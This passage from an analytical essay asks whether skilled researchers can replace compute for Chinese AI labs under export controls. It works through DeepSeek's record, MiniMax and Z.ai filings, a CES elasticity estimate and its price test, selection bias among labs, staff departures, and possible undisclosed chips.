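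One of the omissions, mixture of experts, matters particularly for DeepSeek because it provided nearly all of V3's saving in operations. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that it gives a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies that found larger gains, sevenfold at 10^22 operations in one and 20-fold at 10^20 in the other. In both studies, the gain grows with compute. Josephson may well be right about DeepSeek's main technique, then, even though his team's experiments don't show it.

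### What scale dependence does to discovery

A technique whose gain grows with scale is easier to recognize in a large experiment. New methods have to beat a baseline that researchers have spent years tuning, and a badly chosen setting can hide a small advantage. Forethought imagines a world where nobody had invented the transformer. Even a clumsy first version would beat an LSTM by a wide margin with today's compute, but a researcher with much less compute would need better judgment to see that the idea was promising.

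Skilled labor can therefore replace some experiment compute, but how much depends on how regular the trends are. If a trend is smooth, as it is for the transformer, a good team can measure the slope at several small sizes and extrapolate. They can't do this for a technique that has no effect below some threshold size.

Reinforcement learning may have such a threshold, because a model that almost never solves a problem gets no training signal. Forethought thinks it fairly likely that reinforcement learning depends strongly on scale, but knows of no conclusive evidence. DeepSeek's preparatory tests for R1 used a 30-billion-parameter model, which was small for the company but hundreds of times larger than the models in the academic experiments.

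Small tests can also be misleading. Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale," as Epoch AI reports. Forethought cites a paper that found that filtering training data helped small runs but eventually hurt large ones. A laboratory without enough compute for intermediate tests has to discover such failures in its final run, where they waste the most compute.

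Forethought also estimates how much slower progress would have been without growing compute, using figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach study. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold for developers whose training runs kept growing, doubling about every 7 months. For a developer limited to 10^18 operations per run, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain would have come from the transformer. However, much of this difference is in how much a developer gains from using known methods, and it doesn't measure how many new ones a laboratory with small runs would have found.

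### A laboratory with a tenth of the experiment compute

If a laboratory loses 90% of its experiment compute but keeps all its researchers, it can run a tenth as many experiments of the same size, or the same number at a tenth of the size.

If small tests are a good guide to large runs, a laboratory with less compute should be able to run smaller tests and lose little. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, this is the case where x, the factor for predictive value, is large. Even with every experiment kept at full size, a tenth of the compute in Barnett's list would cover the 26 of the 36 innovations that needed the least compute. That calculation is generous because it assumes the laboratory knows in advance which ideas will succeed. Still, on this view, the laboratory should keep producing important methods at close to its old rate.

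If the valuable techniques depend on scale, the laboratory should do worse, but it would not miss all of them. If a technique's gain grows with compute as fast as the transformer's, a test at a tenth of the size would show a gain 1.9 times smaller. The transformer's gain of about 77 at 2017 compute levels would have appeared as about 40, which nobody would overlook. A technique with a gain of 1.5 at the original test size would appear as 0.8, and a sensible team would drop it. The laboratory would therefore still find the rare large breakthroughs and the improvements that work at any size, but miss many moderate ones that become valuable at larger scale. It would also fall behind on the improvements that work at any size because, as Sanderson and colleagues point out, laboratories with more compute can search for those more widely too.

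DeepSeek's record does not show which of these predictions is right. The published experiments behind its version of mixture of experts and latent attention would each have taken two to three days on V3's cluster, or less than a month on a tenth of it. A tenfold cut in compute would have delayed this work but not prevented it, whichever side is right about scale.

The number of unpublished tests could change that. If DeepSeek tried fifty designs for every one that worked, and each test took two days on the full cluster, the search would take 100 days, or nearly three years on a tenth of the cluster. Labor could then make up for the missing chips only if the researchers were skilled enough to rule out most of the fifty designs without testing them.

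## What Chinese laboratories spend on staff and on compute

If Chinese laboratories make up for missing chips with skilled people, they should employ more labor per unit of compute than American laboratories do. MiniMax and Z.ai are the best companies for testing this because they report spending on both staff and R&D compute (all the compute used for experiments and training) in their stock-market filings.

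### Experiments and final runs

According to Denain and Wu, MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute and Z.ai spent $216 million, while OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024. Final training runs accounted for 22.6 percent of R&D compute at MiniMax, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 9.6 percent at OpenAI.

If a laboratory replaced some experiments with careful thought, final training runs would make up a larger share of its R&D compute. MiniMax's estimated share is more than twice OpenAI's, which seems to support the idea that laboratories can substitute research labor for compute, but the estimates have wide error bars.

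The filings give total R&D compute but not the cost of each final run. Denain and Wu calculated that from the number of operations each released model took to train:

cost = operations ÷ (peak chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For most models, they used the H800's peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. They estimated utilization, the fraction of that speed a chip reaches in practice, at 15 to 35 percent for pretraining, and the price of a chip-hour at $1.50 to $3.00. With these ranges, a run of 10^24 operations could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million.

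To see how much this matters, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly chosen values. Each time, they applied the same price and utilization to all the models, so an error in either does not average out across a company's releases. Their utilization range for reinforcement learning is even less certain, because the main text gives 5 to 20 percent and the appendix gives 1 to 10 percent. They also assumed that companies spend the money about three months before releasing a model.

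The biggest problem is a single MiniMax model, the video generator Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu think its final run cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a middle estimate of $18 million, or about 40 percent of what MiniMax spent on final runs for its 2025 models. Without the Hailuo models, the share MiniMax spent on final runs falls to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 6.4 to 23.5. That is a little too low because the total still includes the experiments for Hailuo, but even so, MiniMax may not differ from OpenAI at all.

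Even if the difference is real, it might come from copying the leaders' methods, which also reduces the number of experiments needed. Denain and Wu find this plausible for MiniMax, which Anthropic accuses of training on outputs from its model Claude. But Z.ai is also behind the frontier, and its share is close to OpenAI's.

The dollar amounts and the shares also cover different periods. MiniMax's $141 million matches its spending for 2024, while its 22.6 percent covers the year to September 2025, when it spent about $180 million. Z.ai's $216 million is probably for 2024 too, because Epoch AI puts its R&D compute at $183 million in the first half of 2025 alone. Multiplying the amounts by the shares would give the wrong cost for the final runs.

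No company reports experiment compute separately, but total R&D compute is a usable proxy because final training runs take up only a small part of it.

### Staff costs

MiniMax has shifted its research budget from people to compute. Its pre-listing prospectus gives the amounts since the company was founded in 2022. Staff costs here include stock awards.

| MiniMax's R&D spending, millions of dollars | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January–September 2025 |
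|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and experiment compute | 4.1 | 47.2 | 140.6 | 142.4 |
| R&D staff | 5.5 | 20.5 | 45.1 | 34.9 |
| Compute per dollar of staff | 0.75 | 2.30 | 3.12 | 4.08 |

The jump after 2022 mostly reflects a new company starting to train large models. But the ratio kept rising afterwards, as the United States tightened its controls. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent 38 percent more on R&D compute than in the same months of 2024, and almost exactly the same amount on R&D salaries. If the company had been replacing compute with labor, its spending on salaries would have risen relative to its spending on compute.

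These figures cover nearly all of MiniMax's compute because the company owns no training clusters and rents from Chinese and Singaporean cloud companies, according to *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Z.ai's spending is harder to measure, partly because Denain and Wu's figure leaves out equipment that the company owns or leases. Z.ai has also moved from leasing machines to buying computing services. The *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* from Knowledge Atlas Technology, Z.ai's listed parent, gives this as the main reason that capital expenditure fell from about $64 million to $10 million. Part of the recent growth in Z.ai's payments for computing services therefore reflects a change in accounting.

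Epoch AI's figures for 2025 are the most useful for a comparison with an American laboratory, although they don't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses.

| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, nine months | Z.ai, six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Staff | not separate | 48 | 72 |
| Everything except compute | 2,900 | 134 | 120 |
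| R&D compute per dollar of staff | at least 1.4 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| R&D compute per dollar of everything except compute | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The last row is the only like-for-like comparison. Z.ai spent slightly more on R&D compute per dollar of other spending than Anthropic, and MiniMax spent less, partly because its other spending included $36 million to promote its products. With spending scaled to a full year, the two Chinese companies together spent $1.33 on R&D compute for each dollar of other spending, compared with $1.41 for Anthropic.

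The Chinese companies do not spend noticeably more on labor per unit of compute, but they probably employ more people per unit because Chinese salaries are lower.

### Compute per employee

MiniMax had 385 employees in September 2025, nearly 74 percent of them in R&D, according to Deep News' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025). Z.ai ended 2025 with 1,094 permanent employees. GMT8 Press' *New stock news* (2025), citing Z.ai's prospectus, also puts the company's R&D share at 74 percent.

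| | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| R&D compute in a year | $180 million | $366 million |
| Employees | 385 | 1,094 |
| R&D compute per employee | $467,000 | $335,000 |
| R&D compute per R&D employee | $632,000 | $452,000 |

MiniMax's compute spending is for the year to September 2025. Z.ai's is estimated by doubling its compute spending in the first half of 2025, which is reasonable because its total R&D spending was almost the same in both halves. Z.ai was hiring during 2025, so dividing by its year-end staff somewhat understates its compute spending per head.

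OpenAI would have needed about 10,700 employees in 2024 to have as little R&D compute per employee as MiniMax. It had far fewer, so it had more compute per employee. This difference would be expected if Chinese laboratories were using labor in place of scarce compute, but lower salaries in China would also produce it, even without chip controls.

MiniMax's latest accounts suggest that its mix of staff and compute depended more on money than on access to chips. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports $296.9 million in R&D spending and $68.9 million in company-wide pay. Even if all that pay went to R&D staff, $228 million of the R&D spending went to something else. In 2025, compute made up 98 percent of MiniMax's non-pay R&D spending. If that share held in 2026, the company spent at least $223 million on R&D compute in six months.

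By then MiniMax had 568 employees. Its annualized spending on R&D compute was at least $786,000 per employee, about two-thirds more than in the year to September 2025. With more money after its listing, MiniMax increased its compute spending about 2.5-fold but its staff by only 48 percent. Higher rental prices may account for some of the increase in spending, since Z.ai's parent reported a shortage of computing power from February 2026. But MiniMax was evidently still able to rent much more compute while the export controls were in force.

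Pay is a poor measure of labor in these accounts. Z.ai's parent spent about $189 million on pay in 2025, or $173,000 per employee, but its stock awards rose from $3 million in 2024 to $78 million in 2025, the year before its listing. An increase like that makes labor look more expensive or more plentiful even if the company does no more research.

Headcount is also becoming a less reliable measure of labor. MiniMax uses its own AI agents for software development, and Z.ai's parent encourages all its employees to hand routine work to its agent, AutoClaw. These agents supply some of the labor but run on chips, so the companies may record their cost as compute.

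### When both inputs are smaller

DeepSeek had both fewer researchers and fewer chips than its leading American rivals. Discussions of its success usually mention only the chips, but the smaller staff greatly changes what its record can show about σ.

Suppose a laboratory has a tenth of a rival's experiment compute and a fifth of its staff. It has twice as much labor per unit of compute, so it might seem to be using people in place of chips. With equal weights in the CES function, its research output relative to the rival's would be:

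| σ | Relative output | Productivity needed to match the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.146 | 6.9 times |
| 1 | 0.141 | 7.1 times |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 7.5 times |

This laboratory has no extra labor to replace compute with, so the value of σ hardly matters. To keep up with its rival, it has to get about seven times as much research out of the same inputs, however easily labor can replace compute.

A laboratory might be more productive without substituting labor for compute. It might have better management, better judgment about which ideas to test, or more talented researchers, each of whom would count as more than one unit of labor. It might also use knowledge that others paid for, such as published methods or the outputs of stronger models.

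The same applies to MiniMax and Z.ai, which have small budgets for both staff and compute. Testing whether research labor can replace compute would require a Chinese laboratory that had lost much of its compute but had at least as many good researchers as OpenAI.

### The price test

Economists can also estimate σ without measuring research output, by looking at how firms respond to prices. Whitfill and Wu base this method on the assumption that a laboratory obtains a given amount of research at the lowest cost. Let w be the cost of employing a researcher and r the price of a unit of compute. The cheapest mix is the one where an extra dollar of compute adds as much research as an extra dollar of labor. If the dollar of compute added more, the laboratory could save money by buying more compute and hiring fewer people.

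For the CES function, where K is research compute, L is labor and γ is the weight on compute, that condition is:

(γ/(1−γ)) × (L/K)^(1/σ) = r/w

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

ln(K/L) = σ ln(γ/(1−γ)) + σ ln(w/r)

The first term on the right is constant if all laboratories share the same σ and γ. Subtracting one laboratory's equation from another's cancels it, so σ is the difference in ln(K/L) divided by the difference in ln(w/r).

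Consider an invented case in which a Chinese laboratory has one-sixth as much compute per head as an American one, and its wages relative to the price of compute are half as high. Then:

σ = ln(1/6) ÷ ln(1/2) ≈ 2.6

On this reading, the Chinese laboratory responded to a twofold difference in the relative price of staff and compute with a sixfold difference in its mix of the two, so it must be able to substitute one for the other easily. If that were right, export controls would do little lasting damage to a laboratory that could hire more staff.

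### What rationing does to the test

The calculation assumes that the Chinese laboratory could have bought as much compute as it wanted at the market price. If the export controls prevented this, they partly explain its low compute per head, and the calculation should use the shadow price of compute, which is higher than the market price.

If the shadow price is three times the market price, the laboratory's relative wage is one-sixth of the American one instead of half, and σ = ln(1/6) ÷ ln(1/6) = 1. The estimate falls from easy substitution to the borderline case, even though the laboratory has the same staff and chips.

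| Shadow price ÷ market price | Wage relative to the true price of compute, compared with the US | Estimated σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2.6 |
| 1.5 | 1/3 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1/10 | 0.8 |

Ignoring rationing always raises the estimate in this example, because the test mistakes an effect of the controls for flexibility on the laboratory's part. Tighter controls therefore make a laboratory appear more willing to do without compute.

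Applying the test roughly to the real accounts gives even less support for substitution. For each dollar of other spending, the two Chinese companies spent about 94 percent as much on R&D compute as Anthropic did. If relative wages in China are again half the American level, and other spending stands in for labor, the Chinese companies used 0.47 times as much compute per unit of labor as Anthropic, which implies a σ of about 1.1. A shadow price of compute only 7 percent above the market price would lower the estimate to 1, and one three times the market price would lower it to 0.4. The wage gap is an assumption, and "other spending" includes advertising and rent, so this calculation shows how sensitive the test is but does not establish the value of σ.

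There is some evidence of rationing at Z.ai (Knowledge Atlas Technology). The company said that demand for its models exceeded supply in early 2026, even though it had raised the price of access by 83 percent since the end of 2025. Such a company would presumably pay more than the going rate for extra chips. But it was promoting its shares to investors, and it attributed the shortage to a sudden boom in AI agents, which would have strained supply even without export controls.

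The test also requires the constant to be the same for both laboratories, which it probably isn't if one of them is catching up. A follower that copies known methods needs fewer experiments, which amounts to a lower weight on compute. It would choose less compute per head even at American prices, and in the test that choice would look like a response to prices.

### An estimate from four laboratories

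Whitfill and Wu applied the price test to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, although the periods they list add up to only 25 company-years. DeepSeek appears only for 2023 and 2024.

The main model gives σ = 2.58, which is close to the invented example by coincidence. The alternative model counts experiments near the size of the largest models instead of measuring raw compute, and gives σ = −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be of no use without extra experiments.

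Neither estimate provides much evidence about China. The method gives each company its own constant, so it uses only changes within each company over time and excludes the constant differences between DeepSeek and its American rivals. DeepSeek has two years of data and therefore contributes only one year-to-year change. Almost all the evidence comes from companies that the export controls did not restrict.

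Whitfill and Wu also had no data on research compute. They assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, and took training compute from estimates for released models. Denain and Wu's breakdown suggests a much higher ratio. OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on its final training runs in 2024, Z.ai about seven times as much, and MiniMax between three and four times as much.

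If the assumed ratio of research compute to training compute were wrong by the same factor for every company and year, the constant in the main model would absorb the error. But the ratio differs between companies, and it may well have changed over ten years. The assumption is a bigger problem for the alternative model, which is supposed to measure how companies respond when the number of frontier-sized experiments they can run changes. If research compute is always a third of training compute, that number never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong."

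The main result is not very stable either. With data from 2020 onwards, the estimate of σ falls to 1.49 (standard error 0.67), so σ could easily be below 1. A different way of calculating the price of compute gives 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but an estimate of 0.89 would make compute and labor complements instead of substitutes.

MiniMax's accounts help explain why the main model tends to produce a high σ. The company's R&D spending on compute per dollar spent on staff rose 1.8-fold between 2023 and 2025. If salaries stayed the same while a dollar bought 1.3 times as much computing power each year, the price test would give a σ of about 2. But MiniMax also had a reason to buy more compute regardless of relative prices, because competitive models were getting larger. OpenAI and the others had the same reason. Whitfill and Wu point out that growth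 in training compute explains much of the variation in their data.

### How much a loss of compute slows research

Without a good estimate, forecasters rely on judgment. One AI researcher guesses that a laboratory with a fifth of the compute and the same staff would make algorithmic progress about half as fast. He assumes a Cobb–Douglas function, in which σ is exactly 1, and gives compute an exponent of about 0.5, so progress would be slower by a factor of 5^0.5, or about 2.2. Survey answers collected for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, imply an exponent of 0.43 and a slowdown by a factor of almost exactly two.

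He expects a larger slowdown, about 3.5-fold, once AI systems do all the research. Losing compute would then reduce the number of AI researchers as well as the number of experiments.

His guess for human researchers implies that the damage from export controls falls between the extremes in the debate. A fivefold cut in compute would halve a laboratory's pace of discovery, which is serious but far less than a fivefold slowdown. He limits the guess to modest changes from current levels, so applying it to the 11-fold gap in R&D compute between Anthropic and Z.ai would be risky.

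Even an accurate figure for the slowdown would not determine σ. With equal weights and an unchanged staff, a fivefold cut in compute slows research by a factor of 1.9 if σ is 2, 2.2 if σ is 1, and 3 if σ is 0.5. As with a tenfold cut, the three cases differ clearly only when the laboratory tries to make up for the lost compute by hiring.

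## Why DeepSeek is not a typical Chinese laboratory

Much of the case that skilled people can replace chips rests on DeepSeek, which people study because it succeeded. A simple calculation shows how misleading this selection can be.

Suppose 100 equally good laboratories face the same limits on compute and their results differ only by chance, following a normal distribution. One laboratory's result lies less than z standard deviations above the mean with probability Φ(z), so all 100 do with probability Φ(z)^100, which equals one half when z is about 2.46. On average, the best result lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Anyone who studied only the laboratory with the best result would overstate what the limits allow by that amount.

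The next table assumes that one standard deviation is a twofold difference in the compute a laboratory needs for a given result.

| Laboratories | Best result, in standard deviations above the mean | How much more efficient the best looks than a typical one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.9 times |
| 20 | 1.9 | 3.7 times |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.7 times |

About ten Chinese companies made well-known attempts at large models, so the first row is the most realistic. Measured from GPT-4, V3 was at most 2.4 times ahead of a trend of threefold yearly savings, and luck could explain that whole lead. But the twofold figure is an assumption, since nobody has measured how widely laboratories vary.

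### The rest of the group

The export controls applied to every Chinese developer, so a fair test would use companies chosen before anyone knew how they would do. KrASIA, drawing on the Chinese outlet 36Kr, published such a list in 2024, naming six "AI tigers": Z.ai, 01.AI, MiniMax, Baichuan, Moonshot AI and StepFun. TechNode (2025) named the same six in March 2025. DeepSeek was on neither list. When The Next Web named the "original" tigers in 2026, it included DeepSeek and left out Baichuan, which had fallen behind. Using the later list would make the group's results look better than they were.

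KrASIA reported that two of the six had already cut back their pretraining teams in 2024, but did not name them. In January 2025 Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, announced that the company would stop pretraining trillion-parameter models and build smaller, cheaper ones. In KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot*, he defended this as the smarter course. By 2026 the company was selling software to businesses, and Lee was calling it "the Palantir of China."

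Baichuan also narrowed its aims. The Wire China (2025) reported that in March 2025 it stopped selling to the financial industry, three months after launching a financial model that it claimed could beat GPT-4o. Bloomberg's *Chinese AI Startup Baichuan Pivots to Health as Rivalry Heats Up* (2025) reported that its founder announced in April that the company would concentrate on medicine.

The reported reasons were mostly commercial. Lee said investors in China and the United States were turning away from costly foundation models, and Bloomberg linked Baichuan's decision to competition from DeepSeek. If other companies withdrew because of DeepSeek's success, their withdrawal is weak evidence about how hard it is to work with few chips.

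Lee predicted in March 2025 that China would be left with three major developers: DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. This was too pessimistic, as Z.ai and MiniMax have since listed in Hong Kong, and Moonshot was planning a listing at a valuation of $30 billion. Tencent mostly stayed out of the race until late 2025, when it began hiring ByteDance's researchers (Osawa, Liu and Yang, *Tencent Poaches ByteDance Researchers as China AI Race Heats Up*). Baidu denied rumors in 2024 that it would give up general-purpose models, and later released its ERNIE 4.5 model openly, citing DeepSeek's example.

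Companies under the same export rules therefore had very different outcomes. Those that kept competing had a rich parent, access to the stock market or generous private backers, so money is again a plausible explanation for who survived. ByteDance also fits poorly with the idea that scarcity produces efficiency. Epoch AI guesses that its Doubao Pro model was inefficient for its size, though the shortage may have affected ByteDance less than it affected smaller companies.

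### Several successes instead of one

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax have all built competitive models since 2025, and luck is a poor explanation for that many successes. If each of ten laboratories independently had a one-in-ten chance of getting close to the frontier, the probability of at least one success would be 65 percent (1 − 0.9^10), but the probability of five or more would be only about 0.2 percent. Several laboratories also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some of them using several times less training compute, as Epoch AI notes.

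But these laboratories did not succeed independently. If a shared factor raised each one's chance of success to 50 percent, the probability of five or more successes would be 62 percent, even if none was exceptional.

The Chinese laboratories shared a lot, including published methods such as Muon. Other laboratories have copied DeepSeek's flat hierarchy and its preference for young researchers, according to ChinaTalk's article on *DeepSeek-V4*. They could also learn from American papers and models. The laboratories' success as a group makes it unlikely that DeepSeek was merely lucky, but much of what they have in common may come from experiments that others ran on their own chips.

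### Laboratories with few chips outside China

Some laboratories outside China are also short of compute, but only because they have less money. The French company Mistral AI, for example, is free to buy Nvidia's best chips. In December 2023, a year before DeepSeek released V3, Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with a mixture-of-experts design. That design is also V3's most important way of saving compute, so a company evidently did not need to be under export controls to adopt it.

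Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, is another example. Epoch AI reports that it beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks using a sixth as many training tokens. Its developers used distillation, so better algorithms account for only some of that reduction.

These examples suggest that a small budget is enough to make developers economize. They don't show whether Mistral gets as much out of its chips as DeepSeek does, which would require figures for Mistral's experiment compute and research staff. If Mistral did worse with similar resources, something other than a small budget would have to explain the difference, such as DeepSeek having better engineers or being under pressure from the export controls. Mistral also has access to knowledge from the frontier, since researchers have moved to it from OpenAI.

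### What DeepSeek had before the shortage

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses mathematics and AI to choose investments. Liang Wenfeng, the fund's co-founder, used its profits to launch DeepSeek in 2023, according to BGR's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*.

DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026. Liang owned nearly 90 percent of it before then, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. He contributed about $3 billion of the $7.4 billion funding round. Most outside investors had to put their money into a partnership he manages and leave it there for five years. MiniMax and Z.ai, by contrast, depended on investors to cover large losses.

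Swanson and Tobin reported in *Did US tech control failure spur China's AI leap?* that High-Flyer was also one of a handful of Chinese companies that had a cluster of at least 10,000 A100s by 2021. A startup founded in 2023 could no longer lawfully buy such a cluster for its early experiments.

Liang's stated goal was artificial general intelligence. He had little interest in products and did not use R1's fame to build a large consumer business, which left more of DeepSeek's chips free for research. If a typical company uses 60 to 80 percent of its compute to serve users, a laboratory with hardly any users could use 2.5 to 5 times as much compute for research with the same number of chips. DeepSeek did have users, especially after R1, so its real advantage was smaller. ChinaTalk argues that DeepSeek later lost staff and its lead over other Chinese developers because it lacked revenue.

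DeepSeek also hired and managed its researchers differently. *DeepSeek无人创业* ("No one at DeepSeek is starting a company"; Feng 冯, 2026) describes a research group full of graduates from top universities, with only two levels, Liang and the researchers. They have no fixed hours or formal performance targets, and a young researcher with a good idea can get resources quickly. Liang believes that people rarely do more than six to eight hours of good work a day, and that tired people waste scarce compute through poor decisions. Feng gives no figures for how much compute this saved.

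According to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang visited DeepSeek for tech advice*, Lee attributes DeepSeek's low costs to engineering skills from High-Flyer, including scheduling work across chips and managing their memory. He is an outsider and his cost estimates are rough, but his explanation fits what DeepSeek did with V3. If he is right, the company's engineers learned to use chips efficiently while working in finance, where a faster system was valuable anyway.

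DeepSeek is becoming more like its competitors. Some of its investors want it to charge for more products, and in October 2026 it created a product department. All of the about 150 jobs it advertised in September were in engineering and none were in AI research, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek hires 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, application*. DeepSeek developed V3 and R1 when it could concentrate almost entirely on research.

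### The training and careers of DeepSeek's authors

The most detailed public evidence about DeepSeek's staff comes from the Hoover Institution, a policy research center at Stanford University. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, identified 223 contributors to five DeepSeek papers published between January 2024 and January 2025. They found publication records for 211 of them in OpenAlex, a database of academic research, and known affiliations for 201.

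Of those 201 people, 111, or 55 percent, had only ever studied or worked at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution, 31 of them for just one year. Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can train leading AI researchers largely on its own.

They also use citation counts and the h-index to dispute the popular picture of DeepSeek's researchers as inexperienced. A researcher with an h-index of 10 has published ten papers with at least ten citations each.

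| | People | Average citations | Median citations | Median h-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All DeepSeek authors | 211 | 1,059 | 249 | 7 |
| DeepSeek authors on all five papers | 31 | 1,554 | 501 | 10 |
| Authors of OpenAI's o1 report | 265 | 4,403 | 338 | 6 |

DeepSeek's 31 regular authors have better median figures than OpenAI's team, but this compares DeepSeek's core group with everyone on OpenAI's list. When the full lists are compared, OpenAI's authors have more citations and DeepSeek's have a slightly higher median h-index.

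Citations are a poor measure of the skills that matter here. An engineer who makes a cluster run twice as fast may publish nothing, and companies often keep their best methods secret. V3's contributor list also includes 30 people who labeled data and 17 who worked in business or compliance. The data also don't show how many experiments a researcher needs to find a good method.

A more basic problem is that some of the records probably belong to other people with the same names. The American employers in them include Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a maker of fuel cells, and the average author has 61 publications, which is a lot for researchers at a company known for hiring recent graduates. Zegart and Johnston list Bingxuan Wang among the researchers who stayed in the United States, although he is an author on all five papers and, according to Feng, moved from DeepSeek to Tencent in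 late 2025.

The study's claim that most of the researchers with American experience went back to China is also subject to selection bias, because a sample of DeepSeek authors could not include a Chinese researcher who stayed in the United States to work for OpenAI. Carnegie Endowment (2025) used a better design for this question, tracing 675 leading AI researchers from an earlier study of global talent. According to Epoch AI, the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

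A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 authors. The share with purely Chinese careers barely changed, at 145 of 271, or 53.5 percent. The authors' median citation count rose from 249 to 681, partly because other researchers cited DeepSeek's recent papers. To that extent, the increase is a result of DeepSeek's success and cannot help explain it.

### What the departures reveal

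If DeepSeek's advantage lies in a few exceptional people, its work should suffer when they leave. Four of the 31 people who worked on all five papers moved to other companies within about six months, according to Feng. Luo Fuli joined the phone maker Xiaomi in November 2025 to run its AI laboratory, and Wang Bingxuan joined Tencent at the end of the year. Ruan Chong became chief scientist of the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai in January 2026, and Guo Daya took a senior post at ByteDance in April.

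Guo's departure was the most important loss for DeepSeek's reasoning models, because he was one of R1's 18 core contributors. An updated R1 paper had suggested in January that all 18 were still at the company, according to The Star's *DeepSeek stays mum on next AI model release* (2026).

Those who left were still a small part of the staff. DeepSeek's V4 report credits nearly 300 researchers and engineers and marks 10 as having left, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026). Feng considers the turnover among core researchers fairly low.

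DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, after most of these moves, and ChinaTalk ranked it ahead of other Chinese open models. This is some evidence that the company did not depend on any one of these people, but it is not strong, because those who left had worked on V4 or the methods behind it. The effect of losing them might appear only in later models.

V4 was late and did not close the gap with the best American models, but it is not clear that the departures were the cause. DeepSeek had a serious training failure in mid-2025, before any of the four joined their new employers. At the time, it was adapting its software to different chips, and its staff disagreed about the direction of training. If DeepSeek had been partly lucky with V3 and R1, it would also have tended to fall back towards the rest of the group even if nobody had left.

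Competitors value these researchers. ByteDance may pay Guo as much as 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year, depending on the value of his stock options, according to a Chinese press report cited in *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026). At $2 per chip-hour, that sum would pay for more than two and a half training runs of V3's size.

The offer doesn't show that Guo could replace that much compute, because a company with more chips can outbid one with fewer for the same researcher even when labor is a poor substitute for chips. In the CES function, an extra researcher is worth more to a laboratory with more chips, unless labor and compute are perfect substitutes.

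Feng reports few departures since DeepSeek's first funding round, and senior staff now hold valuable stock options. Liang told investors that failing to keep the team together was the greatest risk to reaching artificial general intelligence. He has kept most of the team so far, so nobody has seen what DeepSeek's methods and chips would produce without it.

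## Undisclosed, smuggled and rented chips

DeepSeek's results are a sign of unusual skill only if the company had as few chips as people think. If it used more compute than it declared, the extra compute explains some of what observers attribute to its engineers.

If A is the apparent efficiency advantage, based on declared compute, and u is true compute divided by declared compute, the true advantage is A/u. The table starts from a tenfold apparent advantage, like R1's over o1. Its last column also removes half a year of ordinary progress, at a rate of threefold a year.

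| True compute ÷ declared compute | Remaining advantage | Remaining advantage after ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 1.5 | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.6 |

For V3's final run, u was probably close to 1. DeepSeek published V3's parameters, so anyone can count them, and a false compute total would require a false count of training tokens. Five times the declared compute would mean 74 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B and more than twice the 33 trillion used for V4-Pro over a year later. Twice the compute would mean about 30 trillion tokens, which is less far-fetched, but DeepSeek would have had to misstate the figure in its technical report.

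DeepSeek says its $5.6 million figure excludes experiments, which is where any hidden chips would most likely have been used. A modest error in experiment compute can badly distort an estimate of σ.

Suppose a laboratory has as many researchers as its rival, the CES function has equal weights, and the true σ is 0.5. Outsiders can measure the laboratory's research output but wrongly believe that it has only a tenth of the rival's compute.

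| True compute, relative to the rival | Research output, relative to the rival | σ that outsiders would infer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | no value fits |

If the laboratory has three times the compute that outsiders assume, hiring would barely relieve a chip shortage but would look to them like an easy solution. In the last row, even perfect substitution of labor for compute could not explain the result, because a laboratory with a tenth of the compute could then produce at most 0.55. Outsiders would probably attribute the result to exceptionally talented researchers.

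### DeepSeek's total holdings

DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s for V3's final training run. This figure is compatible with estimates of the company's total chips, though critics often contrast the two. A company with 50,000 H100s could have supplied V3's 2.79 million chip-hours in under two and a half days using all of them, or in two months using a small part of them.

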